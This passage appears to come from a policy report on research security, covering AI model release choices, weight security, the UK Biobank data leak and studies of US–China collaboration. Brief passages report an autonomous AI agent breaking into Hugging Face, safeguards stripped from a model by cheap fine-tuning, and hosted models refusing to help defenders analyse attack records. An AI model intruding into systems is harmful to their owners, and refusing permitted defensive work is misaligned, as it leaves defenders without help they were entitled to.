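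| Ask the government to classify the work | All the information, with criminal penalties for leaks | Only officials can lift the secrecy |

Delaying publication helps if somebody makes use of the time. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker and allow about 90 days for a fix before they publish. OpenAI released the largest version of its GPT-2 language model 264 days after announcing it, according to Commey. But a delay can also hurt researchers, because a rival group may publish first and a doctoral student may need the paper to graduate.

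Leaving out the code protects more when the method is hard to reproduce, and very little when the whole advance is a training trick that can be described in a page.

A monitored interface lets the team see what users ask and cut off anyone who misuses the model, although a patient user can still distil it by training another model on its outputs. The power to cut off access also makes users dependent on the provider. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told MPs that the US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models had proved there was a "kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

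If the team is unsure, it should usually start with a restricted option and set a date to reconsider, because it cannot take the model back after releasing it. For the pump model that date should be soon, since water companies without the tool remain vulnerable.

### Who could review a paper before publication

Researchers understand their own work best, but they also have the most to gain from publishing it. A university committee would be more independent. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has recommended such committees, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. These committees would need members who understand AI and would have to answer within days to keep up with the field.

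Funders can agree on a release plan before the research starts, when it is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what the team will find. Journals and conferences can see the findings, but they often receive a paper after its preprint is online. They can then ask the researchers to withhold the weights, but they can no longer protect the method.

A workable system would have authors answer a few questions about every paper and send only doubtful cases to a committee. If a university publishes 5,000 papers a year and 1% are doubtful, three reviewers each spending four hours on every doubtful paper would need a total of 600 hours a year.

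For the pump model, the reviewers should first ask what it would allow a saboteur to do that existing tools would not. They should then ask whether that ability comes from the idea, the code, the weights or the list of flaws the team found. The list is probably the most dangerous part and adds the least to the science, so the team could publish its method and keep the list private until the manufacturers have fixed the flaws. The reviewers should also ask how long the fixes will take, and record what would change their decision.

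### What journals and conferences require

Academic publishing, however, rewards researchers for sharing their work in full. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Turing Institute found journals often reject papers submitted without data and code. Journals have a good reason for this, because other researchers need both to check a result, but the requirement can also cause leaks. UK Biobank (2026), a charity that gives approved researchers access to health data on 500,000 British volunteers, reports that researchers posting their code for journals have accidentally posted participants' data with it.

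A journal could instead let a reviewer run the code in confidence and certify the result. Readers would have some assurance that the result is right, though they could not build on the code.

The main AI conferences are more flexible than these journals. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist covering whether they are releasing data and code, and what safeguards they have for any model with a high risk of misuse. Authors may withhold code if they explain why, and reviewers should not reject a paper for that alone unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. Reviewers can also refer a paper for ethics review. ICML requires a statement on the work's wider impact. These rules make authors think about misuse, but neither conference checks whether a paper would help a foreign military.

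NeurIPS restricts some sanctioned institutions. In March 2026 its handbook for authors linked to an American sanctions search tool that covered many more organisations, including Huawei, than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott. Within days NeurIPS apologised and limited the rule to the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The narrower rule does not exclude authors solely because their institution is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so many military-linked Chinese universities can still submit papers.

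### A model of withholding weights

The hardest release decision is whether and how to release the weights of a powerful model. Commey compares four policies: access through a controlled service, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards.

The model adds up each policy's benefits and harms over time. If both stay the same from year to year, its main formula becomes

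W = (b − H) / ρ − I

where W is the value to society, b is the yearly benefit and H is the yearly harm. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight, and I is the expected one-time loss from being unable to recall a released model. Harm rises when attackers gain more ability than defenders, and when casual criminals misuse the model.

Commey's formulas imply that withholding makes a group lose 1/(λ + ρ) years of use, where λ is again the rate at which the group finds substitutes and ρ is the rate at which later years are discounted. In the baseline example, λ is still 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, and ρ is 0.35, so attackers lose 0.77 years and defenders lose 0.95 years.

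Now suppose that a foreign state already has an equivalent model, so withholding this one does not affect what the state can do. In the baseline's arbitrary units, releasing the weights with safeguards adds 0.26 a year in general benefits and 0.21 in casual misuse. The one-time loss is 0.38, which is equivalent to 0.13 a year at this discount rate. Release is therefore better if it lets defenders prevent more than

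0.21 + 0.13 − 0.26 = 0.08

units of harm a year. Without safeguards, casual misuse is much higher and the threshold rises to about 0.46. Safeguards can therefore be worthwhile even if a foreign intelligence service could remove them in an afternoon, because many casual users won't.

Withholding a model mainly delays a rival when the rival has few other ways to get a similar one and defenders have many. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, 82% of attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 22% of defenders. If the rival can quickly build, steal or distil a similar model, as a state with leading AI laboratories often can, withholding mainly delays everyone else. Even then, release may be worse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

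**Early access for defenders.** A head start helps only if defenders install protection before attackers find a substitute. Suppose water companies take two years on average to fix their pumps and attackers take three months to find another tool. Commey's formula gives a company an 11% chance of finishing first during a one-year head start, and a longer head start would barely improve that. If fixes took about five months and attackers needed about a year, the chance would be 70%. The team would do better to help the companies install fixes faster than to argue for a longer head start.

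Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted weights in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what a government needs to measure than for choosing a policy.

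In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that withholding a leading model delays access to similar capabilities by roughly half a year for anyone able to run the best open models. Not everyone can, because these models may need a lot of hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3, far more than a small water company would have.

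### The argument that restriction reduces safety

Gomes warns that restrictions on open-weight models would also drive AI use out of sight if users get no supervised alternative. Part of the evidence is a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their staff were using banned public AI tools. The survey shows that office workers ignore bans, but it is weak evidence about withheld weights, because a saboteur cannot download a file that nobody has released.

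Gomes also argues that restricting weights doesn't address the real weakness, which is that people can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. In a 2024 study, researchers did this to a closed OpenAI model with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through the company's own retraining service. This is a serious warning to companies that offer retraining, but they can screen the examples, close the account or withdraw the service. They can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights.

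An incident in July 2026 supports Gomes better. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and the company's staff asked hosted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own computers. The restrictions on hosted models slowed the defenders and had not prevented the attack, which OpenAI traced mainly to one of its own unreleased research models running with reduced safeguards.

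This one incident does not show that every powerful model should be open. Hugging Face needed a capable model under its own control, not necessarily the most capable one. Commey suggests that emergency responders keep a vetted model ready on their own systems, or that companies offer identified responders a mode with fewer refusals.

Gomes would prefer wide release combined with hardware safeguards, such as chips that can prove what they are running and that limit unverified work. These safeguards could make open models safer in the long term, but many chips already in use lack them, and a hostile state could use chips without them. A government therefore cannot rely on such safeguards when deciding whether to release a dangerous model today.

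Both arguments support withholding fewer models and giving defenders better access to those that remain closed. The case for withholding a model is strongest when no comparable model is available and casual attackers would gain a lot from it. The developer should reconsider withholding it when a comparable open model appears. Most university models are weaker than ones that anyone can already download, so withholding them would protect little.

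### Security levels for model weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Level one covers amateurs, and level two covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level three adds organised criminals and insiders. Level four should withstand ordinary operations by leading state cyber services, and level five should withstand their highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach level five without government help.

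A laboratory can protect model weights by keeping few copies, letting few people read them, and requiring a second person to approve any copying. It can also limit how fast data leave its network, as Anthropic began to do in 2025, to give its security team time to notice a theft. A trillion-weight model would take four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second but 18 days at ten megabits per second.

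Speed limits work less well for universities, because their models are usually smaller. A model with seven billion weights would take about three hours to send over the slower connection, and it fits easily on a memory stick.

### The UK Biobank leak

Sensitive data need different protection, because many outside researchers have to use them. A common solution is a *controlled environment*, an online platform where researchers analyse the data without taking them away. Biobank had such a platform, but people still removed data from it.

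On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer individual participants' records. The records had no names or addresses but could include age, sex, lifestyle and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, and Biobank believes nobody bought the data from them.

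The report by UK Biobank's oversight committee explains how the platform failed. In two cases, Chinese hospitals said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers download their results. Biobank believes the people involved altered the data files and exported them as if they were results. Biobank reviewed researchers' publications but not the files they downloaded from the platform.

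Biobank could not independently verify the hospitals' accounts and does not know the sellers' motives. No public evidence links the sale to a foreign state. Like Linwei Ding's theft from Google, the sale may therefore fall outside the narrower definitions of research security.

Older copies are a bigger problem. Until 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download data to their own computers, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) claims that the data have "all leaked" and that Biobank does not tell participants this in its report. Biobank's figures do not prove that all the data leaked, but Biobank cannot rule it out with so many copies unaccounted for.

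Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, which cut off researchers mid-analysis. Some complained of missed thesis deadlines. Biobank first expected to reopen in early May, then in September. On 22 October it announced that an independent security company had approved the platform and that it was waiting for government permission, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By December, Biobank was reopening the platform in stages, and the University of Manchester invited researchers to a briefing on the reopening (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

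Under the plan in *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), researchers cannot download any results at first. Staff will then check a limited number of files by hand; checking all of them would take more than 80 full-time staff. Biobank hopes to have an automated system by early 2027. That system also has to handle AI models, because someone might be able to make a model trained on patient records reproduce them. Reviewers can check a table of averages by reading it, but they cannot tell from a model's weights whether it has retained a patient's record. Biobank could keep such models on the platform and let outsiders send them questions. Researchers could also add random noise during training to limit what a model retains about any one person, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

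Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more broadly that checks before access are not enough and oversight has to continue afterwards. The leak supports this, because the misused accounts belonged to projects that Biobank had approved. More vetting of the registered researchers would not have stopped a colleague from borrowing a log-in.

### Identity checks on public research computers

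Borrowed accounts are also a risk on the supercomputers that governments provide for research. An outsider could use such an account to train a model on chips they could not buy, or to copy another team's files. Users of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol, sign in through their home institution, which vouches for who they are. This is convenient, but it makes the service depend on hundreds of universities closing accounts promptly when people leave.

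A second check at log-in, such as a physical security key, stops someone who has only stolen a password, but not a colleague to whom a researcher has lent both the password and the key. The computing centre can catch some of these cases by looking for an account active in two cities at once, or a climate project that suddenly starts training a language model. It should also make projects renew their list of users every few months. These measures don't require checking nationality and would delay an honest user by only a few minutes.

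### What a university can afford

A company that sells access to its models can pay for security out of its revenue and keep most employees away from the weights. A university has students and visitors who change every year, and it exists partly to share what they learn. Even Biobank, which has government and charitable funders, is automating its checks because of the labour involved. At an assumed £50,000 each, 80 checkers would cost £4 million a year.

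Most universities can afford to issue security keys and individual accounts, keep access logs and set a date for deleting each sensitive file. These measures would bring a laboratory close to RAND's second security level. For a few projects, a university could reach the third level by using a separate network and requiring two people to approve copying. A university cannot realistically defend a model against a determined state intelligence service, so it should avoid holding weights that such a service would work hard to steal.

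University researchers can still study withheld models on a company's computers or at a secure national facility. They would give up some independence, because a company could end their access if it disliked their findings. The university should therefore agree with the company in advance on how long access will last and what security information the company may remove from a paper. The agreement should also prevent the company from blocking publication of the rest.

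## What restrictions have done to science so far

Restrictions on research should reduce harmful transfers, such as stolen model weights or practical help for a foreign army. They may also end useful collaborations, push researchers abroad and make those who stay less productive. Several research teams have measured these drawbacks, mostly in the United States after 2018, but almost nobody has measured the reduction in harmful transfers.

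### Why the benefit goes unmeasured

Prevented thefts leave no record, so governments can count only the thefts they detect, and that count also depends on how hard they look. Suppose foreign agents steal research 100 times a year and investigators detect 5% of the thefts, or five cases. New rules then cut the thefts to 60 and double the detection rate to 10%. The number of known cases rises to six, even though the rules have prevented 40% of the thefts.

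Counting refusals doesn't help much either because, as with vetting, nobody learns how many were justified. A foreign agency may also switch to another route, for instance by hiring a researcher after a funder has stopped supporting that researcher's co-authored papers.

The harm restrictions do to science is easier to study than their benefits, because papers, grants and changes of employer leave public records. The published evidence would therefore make restrictions look bad even if they worked well. Researchers have mainly used four methods, which support different conclusions.

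| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publication counts | How many joint papers appeared, in which fields and between which countries | Why the number changed, or which collaborations never began |
| Surveys | What the people who replied fear, intend or say they have done | What everyone else thinks, or whether people act on their intentions |
| Interviews | How a restriction changed particular people's decisions | How common such changes are |
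| Before-and-after comparison with a control group | How much an affected group changed relative to a similar group | The effect of one policy, if something else hit the affected group at the same time |

### Fewer joint papers between the United States and China

In 1970, only 2% of scientific papers had authors in more than one country. The OECD puts the share in its member countries at 22% in 2013 and 27% in 2023. Growth has stalled, however. The rates for the United States and the EU have barely moved since 2018, and China's fell significantly between 2020 and 2023, largely because its work with the United States dropped sharply.

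The OECD takes these figures from Scopus, a large database of publications, and uses the authors' institutional addresses. For a country's overall rate, a paper with authors in two countries counts partly for each. For a pair of countries, the OECD counts every joint paper in full and adjusts for the size of both research systems:

intensity = J / √(A × B)

where J is the number of joint papers, and A and B are the two countries' total papers. This makes large and small countries comparable, but the result can fall without any loss of collaboration. If China's output doubled while American output and the number of joint papers stayed the same, the intensity would fall by 29%.

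That is a real concern, because China's output has more than doubled since 2018. However, the OECD also found that the raw number of joint US–China papers fell in most fields between 2019 and 2023, with particularly large drops in the natural sciences and engineering. China's collaboration intensity with the United States was still considerably higher than with the EU, Britain or Japan.

The pandemic is an alternative explanation, since it stopped visits and delayed laboratory work. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), a study of China, the EU and the United States from 2016 to 2021, concludes that political tensions mattered more, especially for US–China work. Its most direct evidence is a fall in the number of authors who gave addresses in both countries. That evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because travel bans also made it harder to hold two posts. The OECD's European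 figures are more persuasive, because China's ties with the EU kept strengthening over the same period even though the pandemic kept Europeans out of China too.

But politics includes much more than research security. Visa refusals, general hostility and China's own policies could all have reduced joint work, and publication counts cannot separate their effects.

China's growth is another cause, because a researcher in Shanghai now has many more strong potential partners at home than ten years ago. Wagner reports that papers written entirely within China had 15% fewer citations than the world average in 2018, after adjusting for field and year, and reached the average around 2024 or 2025. From 2018 to 2022, China's internationally co-authored papers had 72% to 86% more citations than the world average, so Chinese researchers still had good reason to work with foreigners.

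### Did sensitive fields lose the most?

If security policy were driving the decline, collaboration should have fallen most in fields with military uses. Wagner tested this in *The Securitization of Science*, a draft for a conference in June 2026. The study sorts fields of Chinese research into high, medium and low dual-use potential, and compares how much the share of papers with international co-authors fell in each group after 2018.

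The result was the opposite of the prediction. The share fell by only three to six percentage points in sensitive fields such as computer science, engineering and physics, but by eight to 24 points in psychology, nursing, dentistry and other fields with little military use. Wagner attributes this to researchers giving up the ties they valued least. If so, restrictions mostly end collaborations that raised little security concern.

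The number of China's joint international papers grew by almost two-thirds between 2018 and 2025, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000, while their share of its output fell from 23% to 18%. Total output rose from about 604,000 papers to 1.31 million. (Wagner calls this a 54% increase, but the counts imply 117%.) The international figures here are total output minus purely domestic papers.

Wagner's finding and the OECD's can both be true, even though the OECD's figures show US–China work falling particularly sharply in the natural sciences and engineering. Wagner counts China's partners in every country together, so the international share would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American co-author with a German one. American policy may therefore have reduced American collaboration in sensitive fields without reducing China's access to foreign expertise, which would be worse for the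 United States than no effect at all.

The comparison between fields also has weaknesses. A field that starts with a high international share has more percentage points to lose, and China has encouraged domestic research in several of the health fields that fell furthest. The draft's abstract describes 27 fields up to 2025, but its methods section describes up to 24 fields with yearly figures to 2022. Wagner does not claim to have measured the effect of any policy, and notes that the data cannot show partnerships that never formed.

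Wagner also compared the wording of computer science titles and abstracts in samples from 2014–2017 and 2019–2023. The later sample had about 5,000 papers with a Chinese address and 8,000 from the whole world. "Jamming" became 51% less frequent in the Chinese papers but almost five times as frequent worldwide. "Surveillance" fell by 45% in the Chinese papers and rose by 17% worldwide. "Agriculture" became about 17 times as frequent in the Chinese papers and about four times as frequent worldwide. Wagner suggests that researchers were describing similar work in more harmless-sounding terms.

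This evidence is weak. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese papers, but its synonym "face recognition" fell by about 31% there and 32% worldwide. "Drone" became seven times as frequent in the Chinese papers, which is odd if their authors were hiding military uses. The samples also include papers written entirely in China, whose authors had less reason to worry about American funders.

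### The China Initiative

The US Department of Justice started the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage by China, and ended it on 23 February 2022. Investigators looked into at least 150 scientists and prosecutors charged about two dozen, according to the South China Morning Post. Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* reports that most cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries. Prosecutors dropped others, including the case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. The department said it ended the programme partly because of "perceptions" that it unfairly portrayed people of Chinese origin as disloyal.

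These outcomes show little about how much research China obtained. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* criticises the Initiative for pursuing scientists over their affiliations with China instead of focusing on espionage. The case against Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, was about deception rather than lost research, as was Charles Lieber's. Times Higher Education's *Ethnic Chinese scientists fear heavy US surveillance* reports that a judge acquitted Hu in 2021 after concluding that he had been caught up in confusing rules about his work in China.

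The National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a larger set of investigations from 2018, mainly into scientists who had not declared foreign support. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Some of these scientists lost their funding or their jobs.

### What scientists of Chinese descent said and did

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues, reports a survey of academics of Chinese descent at American universities, which received 1,304 replies. Of those who replied, 72% felt unsafe and more than a third felt unwelcome, according to *In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), a news report on the study. A summary by Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, reports that 61% had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants. In an earlier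 survey led from Arizona, 42% of scientists of Chinese descent said the crackdown had affected their plans to stay.

Frightened people may have been more likely to reply, so the true shares could be lower. There are also no answers from the same people before 2018 for comparison. Even if only half as many were avoiding federal grants, that would be a serious loss for agencies that want the best applicants. The figure for leaving is less alarming, because most Chinese-born scientists in the United States still intended to stay.

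Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' actual moves through the addresses on their papers. Departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The South China Morning Post reports that at least 1,400 scientists changed from an American address to a Chinese one in 2021.

Scientists' changes of address are better evidence than their stated intentions, but they do not show why the scientists moved. Xie said the United States had been losing talent to China "for a while" before the Initiative. Chinese universities were also offering better salaries and laboratories, which would have drawn some people back anyway. Comparing these scientists with those from India or South Korea over the same years would help separate the effect of American policy from ordinary return migration.

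### Output, funding and careers

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared how the work of two groups of American life scientists changed after the NIH investigations began. The first group was 35,140 scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014. The control group was 78,086 scientists who had foreign co-authors only from other countries.

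The method is easiest to see in the citation averages. For the group with Chinese co-authors, the average number of citations to a year's papers was 383.8 before the investigations and 147.4 afterwards. For the control group it was 114.0 before and 47.9 afterwards. Both fell steeply because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The group with Chinese co-authors kept 38.4% of its earlier figure and the control group kept 42.0%, so the effect is

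0.384 / 0.420 ≈ 0.91

or about 9% fewer citations than if the first group had followed the second. After adjusting for earlier productivity and other differences, Jia and colleagues put the loss at about 10%. The number of life science papers fell by only 2.1%.

Most of the 35,140 scientists never faced an investigation, so the study mainly measures the policy's effect on people it did not directly target. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, who described lost NIH funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and a reluctance to start new projects there. Some had moved to other topics. Twelve interviews cannot show which of these mattered most, but they make the statistical result easier to believe.

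The pandemic is again the main complication, because Chinese travel rules would have hurt scientists with partners in China more than those with partners elsewhere. But the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China. Both facts suggest that the investigations were a cause, although the study cannot separate their effect from that of the China Initiative, which began in the same year. The drop in citations also does not necessarily mean that the science got worse, since some of it may have happened because Chinese colleagues stopped following the Americans' work.

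A study across science and engineering found larger effects on funding. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, matched 6,926 American scientists who had at least three papers with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. After 2019, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. Its total funding fell by 10.8%, though this result is less statistically certain. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that part of the federal loss may come from scientists who stopped applying rather than from agencies rejecting them.

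By the end of 2021, 8% of the group with Chinese co-authors had stopped publishing for at least three years, compared with 5% of the control group. In a group of 6,926, that difference is about 200 people. People of Asian descent made up 56% of the group but 64% of those who stopped. (Li and colleagues used software to infer ethnicity from names, which causes some errors.)

Others changed topics, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics after his case. On average, scientists who switched topics lost less funding, but this did not hold for junior scientists, those of Asian descent or those in the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and electronic hardware. Funding figures also don't measure the research lost through switching, since a semiconductor expert usually contributes less as a newcomer to another field.

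### What is known about computer science and AI

Li and colleagues found that the scientists who stopped publishing were concentrated in two broad groups of fields: engineering and computing, and mathematics and physics. This is the closest evidence for AI, but the first group includes fields as different as bridge design and machine learning. Computing researchers may also stop publishing because they have joined a company that keeps its research secret, as many AI researchers do.

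*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) describes the make-up of one group, American computer science professors of Chinese descent. This helps in judging how many people a policy might affect, but the paper does not measure what the policy did to their work.

None of these studies looks at AI separately. Publication records would also give an incomplete picture of AI research, because they miss informal work on shared code and much of what companies do. A country could lose a good deal of informal help from abroad, or gain secret help, without any change in its co-authorship figures.

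### Evidence from Britain and Germany

In September 2026, a report from a University of Manchester project warned that tighter research security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration. Andrew James led the project, with Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026) says that the academics in the study were critical of the measures. British newspapers and universities were awaiting a government strategy on the issue at the time.

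The University of Manchester's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a plan to use publication records to find British academics with foreign co-authors, send them a large survey and interview some of them in depth. The project page gives no sample size. UKRI, which sets security terms for its own grants, paid for the seven-month study. Universities UK International, which represents UK universities abroad, supported it, according to the University of Manchester's *New UKRI-Funded Project to examine academic awareness of Research Security Risks* (2025).

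This design can show how academics understand the rules and why some avoid certain partners. It has no control group, so it cannot measure how much collaboration Britain has lost. Choosing people by their foreign co-authors also tends to miss those whom the rules deterred before they had published with a foreign partner, so the study may understate the effect on newcomers. But academics who dislike the paperwork may have been more willing to respond.

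Science Business' *Restricting international research is largely a European and North American trend* describes a survey in which 31 of the 37 German universities that replied had revised or suspended international partnerships, 18 of them by their own decision. The survey shows that caution is widespread but not how much research stopped, because a university that ended one link with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine would count the same as one that ended ten with China.

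### When a fall is the intended result

People who favour tighter security object that these studies treat every lost collaboration as harmful. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argues that openness makes British research vulnerable to theft, unauthorised transfer and misuse by foreign states. On this view, some collaborations should end. RUSI adds that academics and security officials see the threat very differently, so academics' complaints are a poor test of whether a measure is excessive.

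A fall in the number of papers that British academics write with Chinese colleagues does not by itself show that restrictions have harmed science. If academics obey the British government's call to cut ties with the front organisation that MI5 named, the number will fall a little, and the policy will have worked. The number would fall in the same way if British oncologists stopped working with a hospital in Guangzhou.

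But the objection does not cover all the losses. Jia and colleagues found effects across life scientists at most kinds of institution, few of whom could have been helping a foreign army. Departures to China are even harder to defend as a success. A scientist who moves from California to Beijing brings years of practical skill, which research security is supposed to protect. A restriction that prevents ten joint papers but causes one leading researcher to leave for China could easily do China more good than harm.

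Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the investigations later grew more slowly in both countries, so a supporter of restrictions could answer that the rival also loses. But this is only a correlation between fields and does not show which country lost more. The argument is also weak for medical research, where slower discovery hurts patients in both countries.

### The data that would settle it

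The American funding bans of 2026 are too recent for their effects to be measured, but researchers will have a good chance to do so over the next few years. They could compare Pentagon-funded collaborations with Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, which joined the Section 1286 list in July, to those with Tsinghua, most of which stayed off it. The comparison would understate the effect if Americans also began to avoid Tsinghua for fear that it would be listed next. Papers take a year or more to appear, so useful results are unlikely before 2028.

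If joint work fell, a study would still need to separate the collaborations worth ending from those worth keeping. Independent experts could take a random sample of the collaborations that ended and judge what each foreign partner would have gained from unpublished code, data or training. They should also assess similar projects that survived, without being told which projects the rule had ended. If most of the lost projects offered little beyond a public paper, the rule ended the wrong ones. The study should also track whether the researchers changed topic, took company money or left the country.

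The benefit is harder, but not impossible, to measure. A university could hire testers to try to copy a dummy file of model weights before and after it tightened access. If they succeeded in eight of ten attempts before and two of ten after, the university would have direct evidence of better protection without waiting for a real theft.

This would not work for a funding ban, whose benefit depends on what a foreign laboratory fails to learn. Intelligence services may have some evidence of that, for example from a weapons programme that lost its foreign advisers. Reviewers with security clearance could examine it and publish a general conclusion. They would also need to look for failures, such as laboratories that replaced an American partner with a European one within months.

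All of these comparisons need data from before the rule took effect. A government that starts collecting data afterwards can measure how much collaboration remains, but it can't reliably tell what the rule changed.

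## Proportionality and the choice between national strategies

Governments have to decide how strict to make their rules even when they cannot measure how much harm the rules prevent. A restriction is *proportionate* if it prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes. Almost every official document on research security calls for proportionality, but few explain how to judge it. The OECD notes that several countries have guidance on assessing and avoiding risk, but that there is less guidance on which responses are proportionate.

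### A test with numbers

One way to judge proportionality is to put both sides into the same units. A measure passes if

harmful transfers prevented × avoidable loss from each > administrative cost + value of the research lost

The *avoidable loss* comes from the counterfactual test: it is the part of the damage that the rival could not have caused anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 200 international AI projects a year and that 2% of them, or four, would leak something harmful. Checking every project would prevent two of these leaks. Each leak costs the country £5 million, but only 40% of that, or £2 million, is avoidable, so the checks would save £4 million. They would cost £10,000 a project, or £2 million in total. The delays and refusals would also end ten useful projects worth £300,000 each, a loss of £3 million. The checks would therefore cost £5 million, which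 is £1 million more than they save.

Now suppose officials check only the 40 riskiest projects, 8% of which would leak. The checks prevent 1.6 leaks on average, a benefit of £3.2 million. They cost £400,000 to run and end two useful projects worth £600,000 together. The total cost of £1 million is well below the benefit, so the measure is clearly proportionate.

The same figures can be used to decide whether to check a single project. A check costs £10,000 for the work and carries a 5% chance of losing £300,000, so its average cost is £25,000. Checks stop half of leaks and each leak stopped saves £2 million, so the expected gain is £1 million times the project's chance of leaking. Checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 2.5%.

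The table shows how the net result changes when one assumption changes.

| Change | Checking all 200 | Checking the 40 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| None | −£1.0m | +£2.2m |
| Each check costs £5,000 instead of £10,000 | £0 | +£2.4m |
| Leaks are half as common | −£3.0m | +£0.6m |
| 60% of the loss is avoidable | +£1.0m | +£3.8m |
| 10% of the loss is avoidable | −£4.0m | −£0.2m |
| Each leak costs £50m instead of £5m | +£35m | +£31m |
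| Officials choose the 40 at random | – | −£0.2m |

A government can look up the administrative cost, but that matters least. The result depends mainly on how often projects leak, how much a leak costs and how much of that loss is avoidable, and nobody knows any of these well. The test multiplies these three estimates, so errors in them compound. If leaks are half as common as officials think and checks are half as effective, the targeted scheme gains only £800,000 and also fails the test.

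Officials can still use the test by working out how common leaks would have to be for a proposed rule to pass, then asking the security services whether that rate is plausible. If a minister and a university disagreed about the rule, they would at least know which number they disagreed about.

A measure's benefits can exceed its costs even when the measure is too strict. If checks can prevent 60% of the loss, checking all 200 projects gains £6 million and costs £5 million. But checking the 160 safer projects gains only £1.2 million and costs £4 million, so the country would do better to check only the other 40. In its 2024 recommendation, the Council of the European Union likewise advises that safeguards "should not go beyond what is necessary to mitigate the risks at stake". Officials should therefore compare each measure with the next milder one, as well as with doing nothing.

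The test also does not account for who bears the burden of a measure, so a ban on one nationality could pass even if nearly all of the burden fell on people who have done nothing wrong. Governments should treat the test as a minimum and apply discrimination law separately.

### Four strategies

**Openness with advice** leaves the decision to universities and offers them help. Germany is close to this model. According to the OECD, after the German government published a strategy on China in 2023, the country's main research funder and other science bodies deliberately avoided ruling out any countries, institutions or topics, and recommended case-by-case assessment instead. Britain takes a similar approach to research partnerships, although it also vets people and can block some deals.

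The best argument for advice is that researchers will seek it early and that it does little damage if the threat turns out to be small. The main weakness of advice is that, even when it is good, it does not make a university bear the country's share of the loss from a risky project.

**Tiered systems** group projects by risk and apply stronger safeguards to the riskier ones. South Korea's science ministry is developing a category of "sensitive research" between classified and unclassified work, as part of a plan by nine ministries and agencies. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, a public funder, is piloting a scheme for quantum and semiconductor research, modelled on NSF's TRUST process. Experts screen the proposals and ask lead researchers how they check their partners, and the agency then sets safeguards where needed.

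In the worked example, the targeted checks deliver 80% of the benefit of checking everything for 20% of the cost, which is the best argument for tiers. But this result depends on putting projects in the right tier, and officials who fear blame for a leak will tend to put them too high. If the top tier grows from 40 projects to all 200, every project will be checked, as in the scheme that failed.

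**Bans on listed partners** are now the main American approach for Pentagon funding and the planned approach for NSF funding. Canada also uses them for sensitive technologies. The best argument for them is that they are simple to apply.

In the example, a ban ends the project, which loses £300,000, and saves £2 million times the chance of a leak. Even if a ban costs nothing to run and stops every leak, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 15%, and better than a check only when it is above 27.5%. A project with a university that trains missile officers could plausibly be that risky, but this is much less plausible for the average project at a large civilian university. The main failure of bans is that they treat all of a listed institution's projects alike. The assumption that a ban stops every leak is also generous, because the partner may find a co-author in another country.

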